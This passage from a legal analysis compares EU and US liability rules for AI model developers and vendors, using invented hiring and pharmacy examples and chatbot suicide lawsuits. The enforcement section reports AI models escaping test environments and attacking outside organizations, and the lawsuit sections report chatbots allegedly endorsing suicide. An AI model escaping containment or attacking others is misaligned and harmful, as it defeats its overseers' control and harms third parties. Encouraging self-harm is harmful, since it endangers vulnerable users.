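| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Threshold of one third | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The vendor's fine-tuning | 300 million | 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The vendor uses 0.002% of the original computation and would need almost 17,000 times as much to reach the threshold. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it can instead use a third of the general-purpose threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still more than 260 times the vendor's run. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

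The Commission admits that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification qualifies has to document only its own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties in Article 55, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change.

Computation is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to who caused a bias, because a small amount of training can change a model's behavior considerably. The vendor in this example has no duties as a model provider, even if it makes the rankings worse. This gap matters less for a hiring tool, because the vendor must address the bias as the provider of a high-risk system. The pharmacy's assistant is probably not high-risk, so the Act may contain no equivalent duty for it.

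The test also assumes that the vendor made the modification. When a vendor fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer usually keeps control of the weights. The Commission says this control may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model.

### A model whose developer excludes the EU

Suppose an American developer supplies its model to an American vendor, which builds a hiring tool on it and sells the tool in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from that moment, and the developer is the model's provider even if it has sold nothing in Europe itself.

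The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distribution and use of the model there, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If the vendor sells the tool in France anyway, the vendor becomes the provider of the model as well as of the tool. It must then document the model and summarize the training data, which it may never have seen.

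The vendor probably cannot do this properly, but it can choose another model, and the rule gives it a strong reason to. The rule is harder to defend if the developer knows that vendors ignore the exclusion and keeps collecting their fees. The guidelines require the exclusion to be clear but do not expressly require the developer to enforce it. Colorado's 2026 Act has a similar weakness, although a developer there only has to rule out hiring decisions, whereas under the AI Act it has to give up the whole EU market, at least formally.

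The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers or courts, and the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A vendor that does not receive the information it needs can complain to the AI Office. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a vendor using an older model may still be waiting for its documentation.

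The first known inquiries concern security. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

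On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Reuters carried the news the same day (via the Cyprus News Agency). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, neither case appeared to have led to formal proceedings or a fine.

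Both incidents happened during testing, which the Act may not cover. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's position is stronger if the companies were testing a version of a model they had already released, because it treats a company's further development of its model as part of that model's life. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable incidents.

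### What the model developer stands to lose in the hiring example

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the model developer for breaching its own duties, but the developer pays for none of the harm from the employers' use of its model. Its share *s* in the incentive test is therefore zero, so only the fine can give it a reason to act.

In this example, the developer knows about the bias, its model has no systemic risk, and documenting the bias for vendors costs $20,000 a year, which is also an invented figure.

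| What the developer does | Yearly cost | Risk of a fine under Article 53 | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals the bias | $0 | Yes | $2,000,000 |
| Documents the bias | $20,000 | No | $2,000,000, unless others act |
| Documents and repairs it | $320,000 | No | $400,000 |

If we treat dollars and euros as equal, a 0.14% yearly chance of a €15 million fine is enough to make the developer document the bias. Repairing the model costs another $300,000 and doesn't reduce the fine any further, because documenting the bias already puts the developer in compliance.

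The information can still help, because vendors that know about the bias will have to deal with it once the high-risk duties begin. But even if all five vendors make their own fix, the total cost is more than twice what it would have been if the developer had repaired the model.

If the model has systemic risk and the AI Office treats biased ranking as part of that risk, leaving the bias in place could breach Article 55. A chance of just over 2% that the developer would be fined €15 million would then justify the cost of the repair. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, whose maximum fine is €300 million, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough. But a developer has little reason to expect such a fine, because biased ranking is not among the four risks that signatories to the Code must always assess, and the first inquiries are about hacking.

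## The maker pays for defects without proof of fault: the EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act does not make model developers compensate victims, so people who are physically injured have to rely on other laws, above all the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive, which replaces one from 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It covers software, so victims can bring claims against the vendor of an AI product and sometimes the model developer.

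### The case for strict liability and the objections

In the directive's preamble, EU lawmakers call liability without fault the "sole means" of adequately sharing the risks of modern technology. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes the aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers.

For consumers, the main argument for strict liability is that they need less information about the company to prove a claim. To prove that an AI company was careless, a victim would need to know what the company tested, what it found and what it decided not to fix. Under strict liability, the victim must show only that the product was unsafe and caused the harm. Lawmakers also expected people to adopt new technology more readily if they had the same protection as with older products.

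Strict liability can also improve incentives. When liability depends on carelessness, a court can blame a company only for skipping a precaution that somebody thinks to point out. A company that must pay for defects regardless of fault has a reason to look for precautions that no court has considered. Calabresi and Hirschoff argue similarly for making the least-cost avoider pay.

The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, criticized the extension of product liability to software in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), but welcomed the government's decision not to go beyond the EU rules. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), warns of unlimited liability, new duties to disclose evidence and probably more lawsuits. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), pointed to the financial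 burden on manufacturers, especially component makers.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, told German legislators that such complaints came too late, because Germany has to implement the Directive and has no power to correct it (Wagner 2026, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*). The complaints still have some force for a small company that sells a cheap app and faces claims with no upper limit. They have much less for a developer with thousands of business customers, because it can spread the cost of testing and insurance across all of them.

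### Where the new rules apply

As first printed, the Directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December, so products placed on the market on the 9th are covered too.

Each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had consulted on a draft, but the government had not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December.

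At least four countries have finished writing the Directive into national law, and several will miss the deadline. In a country that is late, a victim generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

Products already on the market when the new directive takes effect stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software. An AI pharmacy assistant launched in November 2026 would therefore start under the 1985 rules. A large enough update should bring it under the new rules, because recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied from the moment of the change.

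### Software as a product, and when it is defective

Article 4 defines a product to include software. Software counts whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and whether or not the customer pays for it. Recital 13 treats anyone who develops software as its manufacturer, including the provider of an AI system under the AI Act.

The Directive has no separate rule for general-purpose models, but it defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. A model that a vendor accesses through the developer's online service very probably qualifies as a component.

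The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a vendor builds an AI model released this way into a product it sells, the vendor, not the developer, is liable for the model's defects. A company that publishes a free model to attract paying customers is less certain to be exempt, because the exemption depends on whether the model is supplied commercially, not on its price.

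Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court judges this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the victim expected. It must take into account how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable if that behavior causes harm.

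Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as mistakes by users who aren't concentrating. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A pharmacy assistant that often gives dangerous answers is therefore defective even if a line under the chat window tells customers to consult a doctor.

A maker can release a better version without admitting that the old one was defective, so developers have less reason to fear that a repair will be used against them in court.

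### How liability reaches the model developer

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable for all its defects, including those caused by a component it built in. The component's manufacturer is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. The victim can sue either or both.

A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product also counts as its manufacturer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand will therefore be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money.

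If a model's developer is based outside the EU, as many are, the victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU. The AI Act requires some foreign developers to appoint representatives, who probably qualify, so a company that agreed to handle paperwork for an American developer may face an injury claim.

Under Article 11, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A model developer could argue, for instance, that the model was safe enough for general use and that the vendor put it in a pharmacy without any check on its answers.

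Any maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. What the maker knew is irrelevant. This defense will rarely help a developer whose model invents facts, because that problem is well known. Wagner knows of no German case in forty years in which a manufacturer succeeded with it, and Finland does not allow it.

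### Updates and modifications

Under the old rules, a manufacturer usually escaped liability if the defect arose after the product left the factory. The new rules remove that defence when the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. Martin Schmidt-Kessel, a consumer-law professor at the University of Bayreuth, told the Bundestag that control had replaced the "factory gate" as the dividing line, and quoted Wagner's summary that liability follows control.

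This suits AI products because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model at any time. The Directive does not require makers to supply updates, but a maker is liable if someone is injured because it did not supply a safety update that it could have supplied. If the user fails to install an update that the maker supplied, the maker can avoid liability or pay less in damages.

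A company that releases a model's weights for download can no longer update other people's copies, so it may escape liability for defects that arise later. It is still liable for defects present at release, which probably include most of a model's faults.

Somebody who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Product-safety rules determine which changes are substantial. If those rules set no threshold, a change qualifies when it meets two conditions:

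- it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee;
- it changes the hazard, creates a new one or raises the risk.

The modifier escapes if it proves that the harm came from a part it left alone.

Fine-tuning can meet these conditions even if it uses far less computation than the Commission's threshold under the AI Act. But the Directive treats a modification as within the original maker's control if the maker authorizes it. A model developer that sells a fine-tuning service may therefore remain liable for what its customers do with the service. It is unclear whether an open license that permits any modification counts as authorization.

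### Disclosure and the presumptions

The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. The court can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in a form people can understand. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft law lets courts order companies to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits orders to how companies present existing evidence.

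Wagner points out that the duty to disclose arises only once a lawsuit has begun and binds only the defendant. If a customer sues just the vendor, the court can't use these rules to make the model developer hand over its test results. Customers therefore have a reason to sue the developer as well, even if they expect the vendor to pay.

The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

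- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Wagner notices that the directive contradicts itself on products that break safety rules. Under Article 7 such a product is defective, but under Article 10 it is only presumed to be. The Court of Justice will have to settle whether the maker can still show that the product is not defective.

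If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption based on technical complexity easier to obtain, which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter national rules.

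### Who pays in the end

When several makers are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. National law governs their claims against each other. Wagner explains that in Germany each maker ultimately bears its own share of the responsibility.

Article 15 prevents a maker from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the victim, so a model developer's terms of use don't affect an injured customer's right to sue. National law can't cap the amount of liability either.

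The Directive expressly allows the manufacturer of a finished product to agree by contract not to recover money from a small company that supplied software for it. The supplier must have been a micro or small enterprise, counting any linked companies, when it placed the software component on the market. Lawmakers wanted to protect innovation by small firms, and the victim loses nothing because the manufacturer stays liable.

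Covington found that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out. The German government considered it unnecessary, and Wagner agrees, because German companies can already waive such claims under general contract law. On that view, a very large model developer can ask a small vendor for the same waiver, although Germany's fairness test for standard terms may block the most one-sided ones. Colorado's 2026 Act voids some agreements between developers and deployers about who bears the loss, but the Directive leaves such agreements largely to the parties' bargaining power.

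### The pharmacy's assistant

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and the customer ends up in hospital. The Directive covers physical injury, but the claim may fail because recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product.

The Court of Justice applied the same idea under the old directive in *Krone*, a case about wrong health advice in a newspaper. Wagner thinks the result would be the same if a chatbot gave the advice, even if someone's health suffered. He thinks this is right because a test designed for defective goods is badly suited to weighing freedom of information against other rights.

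An injured customer still has a good argument that the Directive covers the assistant's answer. The recital's examples are finished content, such as media files and e-books, whereas an assistant composes its answer by running software. The Directive covers damage that software causes "through its execution", and recital 17 treats a navigation system's supply of traffic data as part of the product, even though traffic data is also information. No court has decided the point under the new rules, so the customer can't count on winning it. The claim would be easier if the assistant had entered the wrong dose in an order and the pharmacy had sent the medicine.

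If the court accepts that the assistant is a defective product, the vendor is liable as its manufacturer. Pharmacy customers will ask about medicines, so the vendor can't treat such questions as misuse. The vendor can't avoid liability by blaming the model either, because it is liable for the components it builds into its product.

The claim against the model developer depends on where the defect came from.

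| Cause of the dangerous answer | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor omitted a drug-database check that the assistant needed | Liable | Probably escapes, because the vendor's design was at fault |
| The vendor's standing instructions told the model to leave out warnings | Liable | Probably escapes for the same reason |
| The developer's update made the model confuse two medicines | Liable | Probably liable |
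| The vendor fine-tuned the model through the developer's service and made it worse | Liable | Unclear, because the developer authorized the change |

Many cases will combine the first and third causes: the model makes a mistake, and the vendor has no check to catch it. The developer has to prove that the defect is due to the vendor's design, which is hard if a reasonably safe model would not have made the mistake. But it is uncertain what the public is entitled to expect of a general-purpose model. A developer raises those expectations if it advertises its model for health questions. It has a better defense if it tells vendors to add their own checks.

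### Why the hiring case falls outside

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under Recital 24, discrimination and pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or property damage) do not trigger liability by themselves. A job applicant who loses a salary because of a discriminatory rejection suffers both of these harms.

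An applicant who became ill because of the rejection could try to claim, since personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health. The applicant would have to show that the tool was unsafe in the Directive's sense and caused the illness, which very few could do.

The Directive therefore covers none of the $2 million of yearly harm in the hiring example, and the model developer still bears none of it. A rejected applicant has to bring a claim under discrimination law, usually against the employer.

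### What is left for deployers

A business that only uses an AI product is not its manufacturer. In Januschewsky's example, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT is not liable for ChatGPT as a product, but remains liable under existing law for mistakes in the letters.

A pharmacy could still become a manufacturer by building an assistant itself or by presenting the vendor's under its own name, as many businesses do with customer chatbots. If it merely passes on the vendor's product, it may count as a distributor. The customer can then sue it under the Directive only if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the pharmacy fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Denmark's draft goes further by keeping a separate rule that requires distributors to show they were not negligent.

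Otherwise, the customer has to sue the pharmacy under national fault law or for breach of contract. In Germany the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions don't help with such a claim. Wagner calls it absurd that a victim can get access to evidence in a product liability case but not after a road accident, and wants the same right in all civil cases.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to close part of this gap. For harm from AI systems, it would have added rules on access to evidence, and presumptions of causation linked to that access, to national fault law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

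Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that would also cover harm during testing. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," she said. The Product Liability Directive already covers both exploding chargers and defective software, so her comparison supports that directive more than it supports a further law. Her point about testing is stronger, because the Directive does not cover a model that nobody has yet placed on the market or put into service.

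The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents. But the Act is mainly about preventing harm, and it does little for a customer who has already been hurt and can't find out what the pharmacy knew.

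Wagner supported the withdrawal. If he is also right that chatbot advice is not a product, the injured pharmacy customer can rely only on fault law, without the help the withdrawn directive would have given.

### The model developer's incentive

The Directive can give a model developer a stronger reason to prevent physical injuries than the AI Act or either of Colorado's Acts. The strength of that incentive depends on how many victims win their claims and how much of the cost stays with the developer.

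In this invented example, several vendors sell pharmacy assistants built on one model. Together the assistants cause €2 million of injuries a year, and the developer could prevent half of them for €200,000. The table shows what share of the awards the developer would have to bear for the repair to pay for itself, assuming the repair doesn't change that share.

| Part of the harm that victims recover | Awards per year | Awards the repair prevents | Share the developer must bear |
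|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €500,000 | €250,000 | 80% |
| 50% | €1,000,000 | €500,000 | 40% |
| 80% | €1,600,000 | €800,000 | 25% |

Disclosure and the presumptions move the developer down the table because they help more victims win. Joint and several liability also helps, because it lets a victim collect from the developer directly. But if the vendors have waived their right to recover from the developer and victims sue only the vendors, the developer pays nothing and has no reason under the test to repair the model. A promise by the vendors to reimburse the developer would protect the developer even when victims sue it first, as long as the vendors can pay.

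The defense based on the vendor's design can weaken the incentive too. Sometimes it puts the loss on the right company, because adding a drug-database check may cost less than improving the model. But if fixing the model would cost less, the developer should not escape liability merely because the vendor could have caught the mistake. Courts can make that distinction under Article 11, but it doesn't require them to compare costs.

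### Whether deployers will take less care

Strict liability for makers may encourage deployers to leave safety to them. Suppose the assistant is defective and the pharmacy has ignored several complaints about the assistant's answers. Under Article 13, the pharmacy's contribution to the harm does not reduce the vendor's liability to the customer. The customer will probably sue the vendor, because the rules of evidence are easier for that claim, and the pharmacy may never hear about it.

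The vendor can try to recover part of the award from the pharmacy under national law. It can also require pharmacies by contract to forward complaints and pass difficult questions to a pharmacist. Both depend on the vendor finding out what the pharmacy did, and a claim over a small award may not be worth the cost.

The objection is weakest when the deployer uses a product in an unforeseeable way. A product is not defective merely because it fails in such a use, so the deployer may be the only party left to sue. The objection is strongest when the use is careless but foreseeable, because the maker can end up paying for a precaution that the deployer could have taken more cheaply. Makers can design against some of that carelessness, for example by having the assistant refuse questions about drug interactions until a pharmacist joins the conversation, but they can't make the pharmacy employ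 enough pharmacists to answer.

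## Defective design, component makers and agents: how US courts assign liability

In the United States, a customer injured by the pharmacy's AI assistant would usually sue under state law. State courts also call a manufacturer's liability for defective products strict, but for most software faults they ask whether the maker could reasonably have designed the product differently. A separate rule protects many companies that supply only a component, and a model developer would probably rely on it.

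Many courts take these rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. The Restatement summarizes case law and is not binding by itself. States adopt some parts and reject others.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a soda bottle that leaves the factory with a crack, no matter how careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and omitting them made the product not reasonably safe. A warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have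 removed the danger.

AI products will seldom have manufacturing defects, because every customer gets the same model. A corrupted copy running on a server would have one. Courts will probably treat a dangerous answer from an intact copy as a question of design. A customer could argue that the developer intended safe answers, so the dangerous one departed from the design, but that reasoning would turn nearly every mistake into a manufacturing defect.

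### Why design claims resemble negligence

Under the Restatement, the claimant normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available when the maker sold the product. The court weighs the safety the alternative would have added against its cost and any loss of usefulness. This is close to the Learned Hand test, and according to the Restatement's commentary, design and warning claims rest on the same idea of reasonableness as negligence. A maker that has taken every reasonable precaution is not liable for the accidents that still happen.

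Liability for defective design is still partly strict, because a company that sells a defective product is liable even if somebody else designed it. A vendor can therefore be liable for a defective model in its assistant even if it chose the model carefully.

Design-defect claims are easier to prove in California and Florida, where families have brought some of the best-known chatbot cases. Since 1978, California courts have let a claimant win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. A claimant can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court rejected the requirement that claimants show an alternative design and kept a test based on consumer expectations.

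Even in these states, a concrete alternative helps persuade a jury. An age check or a filter is easy to explain. It is much harder to prove that a developer should have trained its model differently, because an expert may have to show that the change would have prevented the injury without making the model worse at thousands of other tasks. Claimants therefore have a reason to focus on the safeguards around the model, which are often the vendor's responsibility. They might spend less by comparing the model with its rivals, if one of them handled the same questions safely at the time and at a similar price.

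### The component rule

Under section 5 of the Restatement, a component maker is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The maker of a sound component is liable only if three things are true:

- it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design;
- the integration made the product defective;
- that defect caused the harm.

According to the commentary, a basic raw material such as sand cannot have a design defect, although a contaminated batch can be defective. Giving technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation.

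The rule creates good incentives when the maker of the finished product is the least-cost avoider. Without it, a steel company might have to check the design of every ladder and crane that contains its steel, even though the companies that design those products already know how much weight the products must bear.

### Raw steel or a faulty brake

A model developer can argue that a general-purpose model is like raw steel. The model has thousands of uses, the developer does not know most of them, and vendors decide which to pursue and what safeguards to add. On this view, a vendor that puts a model in a pharmacy without checking its answers about medicines has made the dangerous choice.

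In some respects, though, an AI model is more like a faulty brake than like steel. It may have a fault, such as a tendency to confuse two medicines, that carries into every product built on it, and a vendor that cannot retrain the model can only try to catch the mistakes. The developer can also change a model that it runs on its own servers long after the sale, whereas a steel company cannot change steel it has sold.

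The better comparison depends on the fault. The comparison with steel is convincing when the danger comes from the vendor's use of the model, but weak when the same fault would appear in most products that use the model for similar tasks. A model that invents facts at a rate the developer has disclosed falls between these cases. It may be good enough for drafting advertisements but unsafe for advice on doses, and a court would have to decide whether the model is defective or only unsuitable for giving that advice.

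The rule on participation can also discourage developers from helping. A developer that sends engineers to design a vendor's medical safeguards has a weaker defense than one that sells the same model and asks no questions. If the developer knows more about the model's failures than the vendor does, the law should encourage it to help.

### The component claim in *Garcia*

The most prominent test of the component rule in an AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots imitate fictional characters and other people. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier language model called LaMDA.

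Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it because it had not released the app. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not assess Garcia's evidence.

Conway held that technology merely similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not count as a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. On participation, Conway relied mainly on the allegation that Google supplied cloud services and specialized chips that the product could not have existed without. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its messages.

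The reasoning on participation is the weakest part of the ruling. Computing power may be essential to an app without influencing how the app treats a child. Conway mentioned an earlier case in which a company that designed car seats together with the carmaker had not participated enough. If supplying essential chips were enough, cloud companies could be liable for the design of many of the AI products they host. However, Google's alleged connection with this app was unusually close. Garcia claimed that the model was first built at Google, and Google later rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

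A Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were separate companies and that Google had not made the app or any of its components (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that a supplier of the underlying technology could be liable.

The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia relied partly on internal Google research into the dangers of its models. Using such research as evidence could discourage companies from studying their own models, because the results may later help a claimant. Product liability discourages this research less, since a company cannot escape a design claim by failing to look for the defect.

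Google and Character.AI agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle the case before any jury heard it. The court dismissed it, giving the parties ninety days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Other courts can find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

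### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only to products, which the Restatement defines mainly as tangible goods. Other things count as products if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. American courts generally exclude ideas, words and information, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, and the bots' human mannerisms, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) overstates the decision by describing it as treating an entire chatbot as a product.

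Her distinction between design and content works for an age check, but it is less useful when the fault is in a model's output, because a tendency to give dangerous answers is a matter of both design and content.

The free-speech group FIRE argues that the First Amendment should protect chatbots from such claims, as it has protected other media for decades. Its page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Judge Conway's treatment of the issue "cursory". Conway had said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech at that stage. FIRE has a point that liability for upsetting or unpopular ideas could make developers suppress them, but this is a weak objection to requiring age checks.

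### *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI

The component rule does not matter in many chatbot cases, because the same company trained the model and sold the product. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their complaint comes close to naming an alternative design, alleging that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If that is true, the Raines would not have to persuade a jury that a safeguard could have been invented.

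*Raine* is now one of the suits in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Judge Stephen Murphy agreed at the end of January 2026 to coordinate the suits and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports twelve cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the number at thirteen. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

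In a related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A separate state suit concerns his killing of his mother. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California refused to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

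Neither the coordination order nor Seeborg's ruling decides whether ChatGPT is a product, and no appeals court appears to have decided that question for any chatbot by 6 December 2026. The closest verdict is in a social media case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*. Hilbert recounts that the judge allowed claims about the design of Meta's and Google's platforms, and a California jury then awarded compensatory and punitive damages against both companies. The verdict helps claimants who challenge a chatbot's features more than those who challenge its answers, because federal law gave the platforms a defense for content that other people had published, while a chatbot composes its own.

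A claimant can also allege negligence, which does not depend on the AI system being a product. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found that the defendants owed a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. In a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A user's crime against other people is harder to foresee than harm to the user.

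### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers would be liable as developers if they caused the harm by substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. The bill would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability.

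This division suits an employer or pharmacy that uses a system as its vendor intended and cannot change it. It deals less well with ordinary carelessness. A pharmacy that ignores complaints about its assistant has neither modified the system nor deliberately misused it, so its customers would need another law to hold the pharmacy responsible. Even if a court treats AI as a product, it must still decide whether a fault lies in the model or in the assistant built on it.

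Congress had not passed the bill by 6 December 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company. A vendor in the pharmacy case can no longer argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that the model's developer trained it badly. The law does not settle whether software is a product or how defendants should split the damages.

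Connecticut later adopted a similar rule for employment in SB 5. Since 1 October 2026, employers have been unable to use their reliance on automated decision technology as a defense to a state discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection.

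### Sharkey's case for product liability

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that courts can handle AI without a new body of law because product liability already adapts to new technologies. She says courts can use it to put losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", another name for the least-cost avoider.

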